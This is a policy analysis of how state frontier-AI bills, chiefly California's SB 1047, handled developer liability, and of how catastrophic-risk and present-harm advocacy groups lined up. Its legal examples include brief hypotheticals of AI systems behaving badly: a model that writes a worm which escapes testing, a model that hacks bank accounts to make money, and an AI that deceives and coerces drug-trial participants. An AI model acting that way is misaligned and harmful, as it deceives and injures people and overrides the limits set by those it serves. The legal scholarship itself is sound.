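# Advocacy coalitions and developer liability in state frontier AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

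## The liability terms and the groups involved

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York considered three bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such bills usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law in 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at the end of that year. All three concern very large harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help. Developers' liability for such harms was among the most disputed issues.

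Two sets of organizations had a stake in that dispute. Civil-rights, labor, consumer, privacy and child-safety groups, called present-harm groups here, worry mainly about what AI already does to individuals, such as software that wrongly rejects a job applicant or a chatbot that encourages a teenager toward suicide. Catastrophic-risk groups worry mainly about mass casualties or the loss of human control over advanced AI. The question is whether the two wanted the same liability law and worked for it together. "Liability" covers several legal devices that benefit different people, so groups that both favor it may still want different bills.

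### What the law already provides

AI developers can already be liable for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Reasonable care means the precautions a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and anyone who injures someone by failing to take them owes that person damages. In California, Section 1714(a) of the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later AI bill, treats this rule as the starting point for AI companies, as for everyone else. New York courts apply much the same rule without a statute.

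Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, applied the rule to three hypothetical cases. In the first, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes the laboratory. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. They found it plausible that a careless developer would already owe damages in all three. They were less sure how courts would treat deliberate misuse by an outsider, since some courts have protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable misuse. A victim must also trace the injury to a particular model, which may be hard when a thief leaves no sign of having used one.

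A bill can therefore add to existing liability, leave it alone or take some of it away. Leaving it alone protects some victims better than others, because the general duty of care mainly covers harm to people's bodies and property. The family of someone killed in an AI-assisted attack has a negligence claim, at least in principle. A job applicant screened out by a hiring program has suffered no physical injury or property damage, and will usually need to rely on a discrimination statute or some new right.

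New duties can also matter to victims even when only the state can enforce them. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a duty to test a model may help an injured person who sues under existing negligence law. Much depends on how the statute words the duty. The table applies the main terms to an invented case in which a criminal uses a company's model to shut down a hospital's network and a patient dies.

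| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Money the defendant pays to the injured person | The patient's family collects $5 million from the developer. |
| Civil penalty | Money the defendant pays to the state for breaking a statute | The attorney general collects $1 million because the developer skipped a required safety test. The family gets none of it. |
| Private right of action | A statutory right that lets an injured person, and not only the state, sue over a violation | The family itself sues over the skipped test. |
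| Strict liability | Liability for harm without proof of carelessness | The developer pays the family even though it tested the model thoroughly. |
| Affirmative defense | A fact that defeats an otherwise sound claim once the defendant proves it | The family shows carelessness, the developer shows that an approved auditor had certified the model, and the family loses. |
| Rebuttable presumption | A conclusion the court starts from and drops if the other side brings sufficient contrary evidence | The court assumes the certified developer was careful until the family produces evidence of skipped tests. |
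| Savings clause | A provision that leaves existing rights and remedies intact | The new statute gives the family nothing, but its ordinary negligence suit survives. |

The difference between two neighboring rows can decide who wins a case. In April 2025 the state senator who introduced SB 813, a California bill to shield certified AI developers, agreed to replace an affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. With the affirmative defense, a careless certified developer would have owed nothing for personal injury or property damage unless it had acted intentionally. The presumption meant that a victim with good evidence of carelessness could still recover damages.

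### Compensation, deterrence and harms too large to pay for

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, liability compensates people injured by someone else's carelessness, and the prospect of paying gives everyone a reason to be careful. Liability serves both purposes in most accidents, but a company can't fully compensate people for harm that exceeds the value of everything it owns.

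For example, a developer with $10 billion in assets might have a new model with a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A $200 million safety measure that cut this chance to 1 percent would be well worth the cost to the public, because it would reduce the expected damage by $1 billion. But the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by only $100 million, half of what the measure costs. A developer considering only its own finances would decline. It would also have no financial reason to prefer a $100 billion disaster to a $500 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

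Economists call a firm's inability to pay for all the harm it causes the judgment-proof problem. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) applies this idea to frontier developers. It cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and AI might help someone release a worse virus. No single firm could pay that much in damages.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the cap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since no court could collect after the worst disasters, he would charge developers earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a far larger one was possible. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives and coerces people into taking part. If 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, ordinary damages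 come to $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Weil would add that amount as punitive damages, or $20 million for each injured participant.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary for AI safety researchers, describes two further parts of the scheme. The first is strict liability, because a victim may be unable to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count a decision not to build the system as a reasonable precaution. The second is compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer must persuade an insurer before it can proceed.

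Weil concedes that courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and that they hesitate to award punitive damages many times larger than the ordinary damages. In his example, the ratio is 200 to 1. He also concedes that the threat of punitive damages will not restrain developers much if they expect few small failures before a large one.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, who co-wrote the 2024 article on the existing law, has since published a longer reply, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that strict liability can make the insolvency problem worse. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt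 the company, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release could persuade a jury that the company had been careful, and the company would then survive.

Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's view that negligence law cannot cover harms that nobody knew how to prevent. He argues that a jury may find that releasing such an unpredictable model was careless, and he found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior impossible to predict or prevent. He also worries that the threat of any kind of damages suit discourages companies from looking for evidence of danger, since having it in their files would help plaintiffs. He concludes that lawmakers need to require companies to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

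The bankruptcy argument is stronger against strict liability alone than against Weil's full scheme, since a developer worth many billions could pay $2 billion after a near miss. The argument also assumes that juries can tell a somewhat safer release from a somewhat more dangerous one, which is hard when experts disagree about the size of the risks. But the two scholars agree that ordinary damages alone cannot deter the worst outcomes. A catastrophic-risk group might reasonably put testing, disclosure and civil penalties ahead of damages, because after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to pay. The right to sue matters much more to a group that represents tenants or job applicants, because a company can easily afford to compensate their losses.

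### The two constituencies

Before 2024 the present-harm groups had mostly fought over particular uses of technology. Civil-rights organizations campaigned against police facial recognition and against software that discriminates in hiring, lending and housing. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck in 2023 partly over digital copies of performers. Privacy advocates had already lost a fight over liability. California's 2018 consumer privacy law lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches, and a 2019 bill to extend that right to other violations failed.

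TechEquity, a California organization concerned with technology's effects on work and housing, states this side's liability demand most plainly. In principles that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, it says that developers, vendors and deployers (businesses that use an AI system) should have to prove that their tools do no harm, and that private individuals as well as regulators should be able to hold all three accountable. Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' association, also defends the right to sue, though its members earn their living from such suits.

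The catastrophic-risk groups came to the legislature from a different debate, over the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text was about lawsuits, but by early 2024 groups on this side had also proposed liability rules. The Future of Life Institute had asked the European Commission for strict liability for harm from high-risk and general-purpose AI. The Legal Priorities Project, a group of lawyers concerned with long-term risks, had recommended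 strict liability to the US Senate for attacks on critical infrastructure.

Two model bills that the institute issued in July 2026 make it clearer how close these demands are to the other side's. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for damages, give victims a private right of action, add civil penalties and preserve existing claims. It is based on a complaint, shared by TechEquity, that victims cannot prove what went wrong when the company holds the evidence. But it would apply only to events that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would fall far below that threshold.

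The companion bill would cover that death. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) treats frontier models as products under ordinary state product-liability law, and it supports this position by citing a child's suicide and a terrorist's bioweapon in the same sentence. Both bills exclude single-task tools, however, so they would not cover a program that only ranks job applicants. By 2026, then, the institute was asking for liability rules that child-safety and consumer groups could use, but the bills did little for the discrimination cases that occupied civil-rights and labor groups. Because the bills were written two years after SB 1047, they cannot show what the institute would have insisted on in 2024.

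Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation each suit some AI harms better than others. On that view, the two constituencies could pursue their different demands through separate liability rules without coming into conflict, as long as legislators had time for both and did not trade one for the other.

Some organizations belong to neither camp, or to both. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while still in high school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, which was clearly a present-harm cause. Economic Security California Action is the state advocacy arm of a national organization that had campaigned for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. Both organizations later co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for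 AI Safety's political arm. Present-harm groups sometimes raise catastrophic risks too. In 2025 TechEquity, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wrote a joint letter opposing SB 813. It listed scams, bias and sexual images of children, then added catastrophic risks, and its main example was an armed AI drone that brings down a passenger plane.

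### How to read registered positions

Much of the evidence on who backed which bill comes from lists in California's committee analyses. Sponsorship is the strongest commitment in these lists. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that helps draft and promote a bill, and the author is the legislator who carries it; in New York, the sponsor is the legislator. Other groups simply support or oppose a bill, or take one of two conditional positions: "support if amended," which means they will back the bill once the author makes stated changes, or "oppose unless amended," which means they will oppose it until then.

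Committees record conditional positions differently. According to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Public Safety*, staff list "oppose unless amended" as opposition but do not list "support if amended", though the letter goes into the bill's file. Under another committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters*, neither is listed. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 2076, an unrelated bill, lists the groups that oppose unless amended separately from the outright opponent. The Public Safety practice matters most for identifying coalitions, because a union that would have supported a frontier bill with stronger liability could be missing from the list, while a company asking for weaker liability would be listed as an opponent.

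Other groups are left out because of timing. One set of California Senate *Committee Rules* for 2025 and 2026 does not guarantee that letters will be included in the analysis if they arrive less than seven business days before a hearing, and it counts only those that clearly support or oppose the current version of the bill. A group that wrote in April may therefore be missing in June because it did not renew its letter after an amendment. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, the consumer advocate Rosemary Shahan told senators that three allied groups supported a bill but were not listed because their letter had arrived too late.

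It is even harder to tell why a group took its position. SB 1047 combined liability terms with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and we can't tell from a signature which of these persuaded the signer. Groups can also oppose the same bill for opposite reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed SB 813. The Chamber found the certification scheme unclear and thought it shut industry out, while the attorneys objected that injured people would lose their claims. These reasons appear only in the groups' letters, which are not always easy to get. California Insider's *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options* reports that two bills to put all such letters online never received a hearing.

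The lists are equally poor measures of effort. An organization that spent months negotiating amendments gets one line, and so does one that signed a joint letter. Testimony helps a little, because under the same committee rules each side usually gets two full witnesses, while everyone else gives only a name, an organization and a position. California's lobbying reports show which bills an organization worked on and how much it spent in total, but not how much it spent on each bill.

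Silence is the weakest evidence of a group's position. A civil-rights group absent from the SB 1047 lists may have disliked the bill, supported it on conditions, missed a deadline or had too few staff to take on a bill less central to its work. Unless a public statement or letter explains the absence, it shows only that the group did not register a position that the committee counted. For New York, the evidence comes mainly from the groups' own memos, letters and press statements, which reveal more about their reasons but leave out groups that chose not to publish.

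## SB 1047 from February to July 2024: the first liability terms and the first supporters

Scott Wiener published an outline of his frontier AI bill in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. BillSponsor's tracking page, *California Senate Bill 1047*, shows the bill passing the Senate Judiciary Committee 9–0 in April, the full Senate 32–1 in May, and two Assembly committees 8–0 and 9–1 in June and July. The legislature printed eight amended versions during this period. The bill's duties changed substantially, but throughout, only the attorney general could sue to enforce them.

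### Duties, penalties and court orders

A developer would have been liable under SB 1047 for breaking one of its safety duties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes these duties as they stood in the March 20 version. The bill covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, roughly ten times as many as the largest models of the time used, and any model of similar ability. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability." If it could not, it would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, test the model after training, and withhold it from the public if an unreasonable risk remained.

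Under the bill, a model had a hazardous capability if it could make any of these harms much easier to cause: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; or other threats of comparable severity.

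If the attorney general had reasonable cause to believe that a developer had broken these rules, the state could ask a court to issue an injunction, order a full shutdown, or order the developer to delete the model and its weights (the numbers produced by training, which the model needs to run). The court could also award money to people harmed by the violation. The committee noted that the state could obtain these remedies only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

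The attorney general could also recover a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, including $30 million in salaries, the maximum penalties were $7 million and $21 million.

Penalties of $10 million and $30 million are small next to the harms the bill was meant to prevent, equal to 2 percent and 6 percent of $500 million in damage. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have reached $500 million only if the model had cost $5 billion. Because the limit depended on the developer's spending regardless of the damage, a company with a $1 billion model could owe ten times as much as one with a $100 million model for skipping the same test.

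But the penalty was large compared with the price of a test. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and took no position on the bill, told an Assembly committee in June that testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. If the tests cost $3 million and the penalty is $10 million, a developer saves money by testing if it thinks the state is more than 30 percent likely to catch it skipping them. The same penalty would do little to make a company buy a $200 million safety measure like the one in the earlier example. The bill relied instead on its ban on releasing a model that was still unreasonably dangerous and on the threat of deletion, which could deprive the developer of the model and everything it might have earned.

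Two further terms made the money easier to collect. Liability was joint and several, so the state could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. The court also had to disregard a developer's corporate structure if the developer had set it up purposely and unreasonably to limit liability and it would frustrate the recovery of penalties or an injunction. A parent company could not avoid penalties simply by training its models in a subsidiary with no money. This would have helped with the judgment-proof problem, but only up to the assets of the whole corporate group and only in enforcement of the bill itself. Someone who sued the subsidiary for negligence would have needed to persuade a court to hold the parent liable under ordinary corporate law.

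### Whether injured people could sue

Injured people could not sue under SB 1047, but a savings clause preserved the claims they already had. The official digest of a spring version, in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), describes a civil penalty that the attorney general would recover. Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee on June 18 that the bill contained no private right of action.

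In the earlier hospital example, a criminal shuts down the network with a model's help. If the developer had skipped a required test, the patient's family could not sue over the skipped test, but the attorney general could, seeking both money for the family and a penalty for the state. The family could not force the attorney general to bring the case, but it could still bring its own negligence suit and cite the skipped test as evidence of carelessness.

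Whether the state could sue in this example depends on whose account of the bill is right, Wiener's or the Senate committee's. According to the committee, the attorney general needed only harm or an imminent threat, and one death is a harm. The $500 million figure only defined the dangers that a developer had to guard against. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June 18 hearing, Wiener says that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had not done its safety evaluation. That would rule out a suit in the hospital case, as well as any suit to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. The Assembly committee's analysis from the same week repeats the broader account, so Wiener was probably simplifying for an audience worried about lawsuits.

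The spring version of SB 1047 included no private right of action, but it would still have helped private plaintiffs. It would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and required it to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by an AI model's hazardous capability. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, would then have decided whether to adopt them. If it had, jurors would in effect have heard a state agency's view of how to judge whether a frontier developer had been careless.

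By June the wording had changed. The instructions now covered "actions involving violations" of the developer's duties, according to the proposed text attached to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The new phrase did not mention injured individuals. On a narrow reading, it covered only the attorney general's suits, since nobody else could sue over a violation. On a wider reading, it also covered a negligence suit in which a family cited a violation as evidence.

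The factors the office had to consider favor the wider reading. They included how rigorous the developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar developers, and whether following it might have avoided the particular harm. A jury asks the same questions in a negligence trial. Another factor was how carefully the developer had investigated and documented the risks. This could have eased Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that avoid looking for danger, because a company that had investigated thoroughly would have had evidence of that to show the jury.

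Encode Justice, a co-sponsor later renamed Encode, openly welcomed the bill's effect on private suits. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, told the June hearing that the bill would clarify developers' duty of care "by building upon existing tort law." Wiener mentioned tort law mostly to reassure opponents. When the committee's vice chair, Joe Patterson, asked whether SB 1047 would stop other litigation, Wiener said it would not and that some lawyers were probably already preparing to sue AI developers.

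Wiener also said that people had urged him to include strict liability, a private right of action and a requirement that developers obtain a license, and that he had refused all three to avoid undermining innovation. He described these people only as members of the community and technologists in the AI field, so his testimony does not show whether the pressure came from catastrophic-risk groups, present-harm groups or both.

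Wiener may have left a private right of action out of SB 1047 to help the bill pass, as California legislators often do, rather than because of any theory about what suits catastrophic risk. On July 2, just before he presented SB 1047 to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, he presented a bill on the companies that manage prescription-drug benefits. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he told members that the drug bill had once contained a private right of action and that he had removed it in the Senate.

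### The changes in June and July

In June the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of the bill. The penalties stayed the same, but the changes to developers' duties would have made violations easier to prove. The spring versions had exempted a developer from most of the requirements if it certified that its model was not dangerous. If a certification made in good faith turned out to be wrong, the developer was excused as long as it reported the error and stopped using the model. The committee removed both the exemption and the excuse. It also replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model with a prohibition, because staff worried that "refrain" might only require developers to try. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

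Other changes reduced developers' exposure. The bill now applied only to models whose computing power had cost more than $100 million, which Wiener emphasized to startups. Developers had to consider official guidance but did not have to follow it, and they needed to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The committee also excluded harm from information publicly accessible elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for a model that repeated a weapon recipe already on the internet. The staff disliked their own wording for this exclusion. They noted that it gave AI some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what their users post, and that the "public" information might itself have come from another AI model.

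The bill now called the worst harms "critical harms" and defined them more broadly in one respect. The March version counted cyberattacks and autonomous crimes only if they caused $500 million of damage. The new version also counted those that caused mass casualties, even if they did little financial damage.

The privacy committee left liability to the Judiciary Committee, and Wiener promised to rework the enforcement section there. On July 2 he accepted amendments that restructured it, and the legislature printed the new version the next day. He said in his opening statement that only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer had failed to do a safety evaluation or had violated another part of the bill. The amendments therefore did not give injured people a right to sue. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce, the bill's main opponent, said that the Chamber was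 still studying the liability amendments but expected its objections to remain.

### The business objection

At first, the business groups complained more about unclear requirements and conflicting rules than about liability. In an April 5 article, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) called the requirements confusing and infeasible and said that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The letters that the Senate committee quoted that month also focused on vague definitions and the risk of conflicting rules. However, the coalition already included the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits.

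By June the Chamber was warning in its letter of "significant liability risks" for developers who failed to foresee and block misuse by others. It argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. At the June 18 hearing, Ronak Daylami, speaking for the Chamber, said that developers were only one in a chain of companies that build, adapt and use a model. Wiener said at the same hearing that he thought the opposition was fundamentally about liability, whatever people said about the difficulty of testing.

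In July, Bennett compared the bill to a law requiring engine designers to certify that nobody could misuse their engines to build a dangerous car, and holding them automatically liable if somebody did. Wiener replied that SB 1047 was not a strict-liability law and did not require anyone to guarantee safety. He accepted the comparison with vehicles but argued that although a pilot who crashes a plane into a building is responsible for the crash, the manufacturer still has to design the plane safely.

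The bill's text supports Wiener's position that developers would not be automatically liable. It required them to provide "reasonable assurance," which the June version defined as less than full or practical certainty, and to prevent unreasonable risks, which is close to the ordinary negligence standard. The Chamber also overstated the risk of criminal liability. Developers had to sign certifications under penalty of perjury, so they could be prosecuted for perjury if they knowingly lied, but not if they made an honest mistake.

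The complaint about downstream misuse is harder to dismiss, and the privacy committee's staff supplied some of the evidence for it. Under the June text, a developer remained responsible for a copy of its model that someone else had fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, unless that person used more than 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model large enough for the bill to cover. According to leaked figures, which the staff thought roughly right, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI advised customers that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. An outsider might therefore change a model's behavior with about one token for every 65 million in its original training, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The staff wrote that it was not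 clear a developer could ensure safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. Their amendment allowed the Frontier Model Division to change the thresholds from 2027 but didn't solve the problem before then.

Wiener also argued at both hearings that the liability in SB 1047 was far narrower than what developers already faced, because anyone injured by a model can already sue, whatever the size of the model or the harm. The comparison is correct, but the bill would have added new liability to the old. Besides private suits, a developer would have had to deal with the attorney general, penalties and the possible deletion of its model, and private plaintiffs would have had new statutory duties to cite. Companies had reason to object to the addition even if it was modest, but they also had an incentive to exaggerate it. They were still complaining about liability after Wiener's concessions on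 strict liability and private suits.

### The first supporters

The three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate committee's April list has 38 other supporters. Most were AI safety research groups, student clubs, startups and investors, including Redwood Research, the MIT AI Alignment group and the Future of Life Institute. The committee's summary mentions support from "labor organizations," but the list includes only one, a district council of the Iron Workers, and no privacy or civil-rights organizations.

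The June list in the privacy committee's analysis is slightly shorter, with 39 names including the sponsors, but it extends further beyond the AI safety community. The Latino Community Foundation had joined, as had SEIU California, the state council of a large service workers' union. It listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends privacy and free expression online, and Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, as "support if amended." Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity also spoke in favor at the July hearing. The table shows where the main non-sponsor organizations appeared.

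| Organization | April list | June list | June 18 hearing | July 2 hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Support | – | Support | – |
| Iron Workers district council | Support | – | – | – |
| SEIU California | – | Support | Support | Support |
| Latino Community Foundation | – | Support | – | – |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | – | Support if amended | Support if amended | – |
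| Oakland Privacy | – | Support if amended | – | – |
| Consumer Watchdog | – | – | – | Support |
| TechEquity | – | – | – | Support |

The first row shows why these lists need careful reading. The Future of Life Institute disappeared from the list in June, yet its representative, Landon Klein, supported the bill at that month's hearing. The Iron Workers may likewise have kept their position but not renewed their letter.

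The institute's April letter is the most detailed statement of the changes a catastrophic-risk group wanted. The institute asked Wiener to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, which it considered very high and almost impossible to assess in advance, and to count property damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as mass casualties. It also asked for independent audits, since companies "should not be grading their own homework," and for limits on private donations to CalCompute, the public computing cluster that the bill proposed. By June, the bill met some of these requests by requiring audits from 2028 and adding mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime categories, but it kept the $500 million threshold.

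None of the requests that the Senate committee quoted concerned damages or the right to sue, even though the institute had already asked the European Commission for strict liability. The requests would still have affected enforcement, because without the threshold developers would have had to guard against a wider range of attacks, including one on a single hospital, and the attorney general would have had more violations to pursue. For this bill, at least, the institute focused on widening the safety duties and checking that companies met them, as one would expect of a group worried about harms too large for anyone to pay for.

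The sponsors' public arguments were also mostly about prevention. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the July hearing that voluntary promises were unreliable and that companies needed incentives to test. Economic Security California Action supported the safety rules too, but its letter to the Senate committee focused on market power. The group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models and could give some competitors better terms than others. SB 1047 required transparent prices and banned price discrimination, and CalCompute would give researchers and small companies an alternative. Even the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, liked CalCompute. The pricing rules and CalCompute gave Economic Security California Action, which had little history in AI safety, its own reason to help lead the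 campaign, regardless of who could sue under the bill.

The aims of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy are less clear. The privacy committee recorded their conditional support without describing the conditions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's lobbyist told the June hearing only that the group appreciated its talks with Wiener. Privacy groups had good reason to care about private suits after an attempt to extend them in California's consumer privacy law had failed. But SB 1047 also raised questions about open-source models and about the personal details that cloud companies would have to collect from large customers. Either group could have been seeking changes on those issues instead, so their support can't be counted as a demand for stronger or weaker liability.

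TechEquity supported SB 1047 even though its published principles already called for private enforcement and for putting the burden of proof on developers, neither of which the bill offered. Consumer Watchdog, which has fought for decades against limits on malpractice damages, also supported the bill. Both groups gave only a name and a position on July 2, so we do not know whether they valued the bill's whistleblower protections, its safety tests or something else. But the lack of a new right to sue did not stop these two organizations, both committed to private lawsuits, from supporting it. The savings clause may have made this easier, since nobody had to give up an existing claim.

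### Who did not appear

Neither the April nor the June list includes the NAACP, any branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Attorneys of California, or the Children's Advocacy Institute. The institute took no recorded position on SB 1047, although it probably knew about the bill. Its lobbyist, Kim Stone, testified for a bill on child performers at the June 18 hearing where SB 1047 came up, and two weeks later spoke in favor of SB 1047 on behalf of Consumer Watchdog.

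Civil-rights groups had another AI bill to work on that year, AB 2930, which covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Wiener pointed to the separate bills on algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes when opponents asked why SB 1047 focused on developers. A group with two or three lobbyists might reasonably have left work on catastrophic risk to other groups.

Peverini (2024), a review of that year's legislation in *Advocate* magazine, suggests that the trial lawyers were focused on other issues. Consumer Attorneys of California and the California Labor Federation co-sponsored a bill in a package that preserved the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue on the state's behalf over labor violations. The California Chamber of Commerce had backed a ballot initiative against that law. The attorneys also resisted a proposal to cut one type of insurance coverage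 for Uber and Lyft from $1 million to $50,000. In both cases, people stood to lose rights or insurance coverage they already had. SB 1047 took away no existing claim and created no new one for the attorneys' clients, which may explain why the association stayed out of it.

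## SB 1047 in August and September 2024: narrower liability, wider support and the veto

On August 15, 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with amendments that sharply limited when the attorney general could collect civil penalties. According to LexBlog, amendments a week later appear to have changed only the membership of a new oversight board. The bill that reached Governor Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), therefore kept the August 15 liability terms. Both houses passed it at the end of the month.

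### A skipped test and no victim yet

Suppose a developer spends just over $100 million on computing power for a new model, skips one of the tests in its own safety plan and releases the model anyway. It has not yet harmed anyone.

Under the July text, the state could have sued as soon as a violation occurred. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, complained that the attorney general could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred." The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million.

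The August amendments removed that penalty in most cases. The attorney general could collect it only if the violation killed or injured someone, led to damage or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could try to apply the last condition to this developer, but it would need evidence that the model was dangerous, and the skipped test might have been the best source of that evidence.

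In the earlier example, a $3 million test was worth running if the developer thought the state was more than 30 percent likely to catch it and collect $10 million. After August, the state could collect only if skipping the test also led to an injury or an imminent threat. If the chance of that was 1 percent, the expected penalty was at most $100,000, much less than the cost of the test. The main financial reason to test was then to avoid damages. A test that removed a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss would save the developer $5 million in expected damages, if courts would make it pay in full and it had the money.

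The state could still sue before anyone was harmed, but it would usually win only a court order, not money. The bill set no harm requirement for injunctions, so the attorney general could have asked a judge to make the developer run the test or withdraw the model. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Nathan Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary." To meet it, the state would again have to show danger without the test results. The amendments also dropped the explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model, although a judge could still order any relief that seemed appropriate.

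The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" would have mattered less in this case. Assurance concerns how confident a developer can be about the result, while care concerns what the developer did. A company that ran every test its competitors run but got ambiguous results might have taken reasonable care without having reasonable assurance. A company that skipped a standard test would have struggled to meet either requirement. Calvin defended the new wording, arguing that developers cannot foresee every harm and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law. The bill kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

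The final bill still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but no longer under penalty of perjury. This change would have mattered mainly to an executive who covered up a skipped test. According to Calvin, the existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would have applied instead.

The state also had a reasonable chance of finding out about the test. The bill required developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026, two years earlier than under the June text, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It also let employees report violations to the attorney general and barred companies from punishing them for it.

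If one patient in the hospital example later died, the attorney general could seek the penalty after all, as long as the state could prove that skipping the test caused the death. Some readers thought the bill required much greater harm. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the state could fine a developer only if its violation caused or materially enabled critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. The bill's text also settles the earlier disagreement between Wiener, who had said that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, and the committee staff, who had described a broader power.

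The attorney general could also have sought damages in that case, including punitive damages. Under the savings clause, the patient's family would have kept its own negligence claim. The developer could not have used its terms of service to shift its liability for the violation to customers, because the bill voided such clauses.

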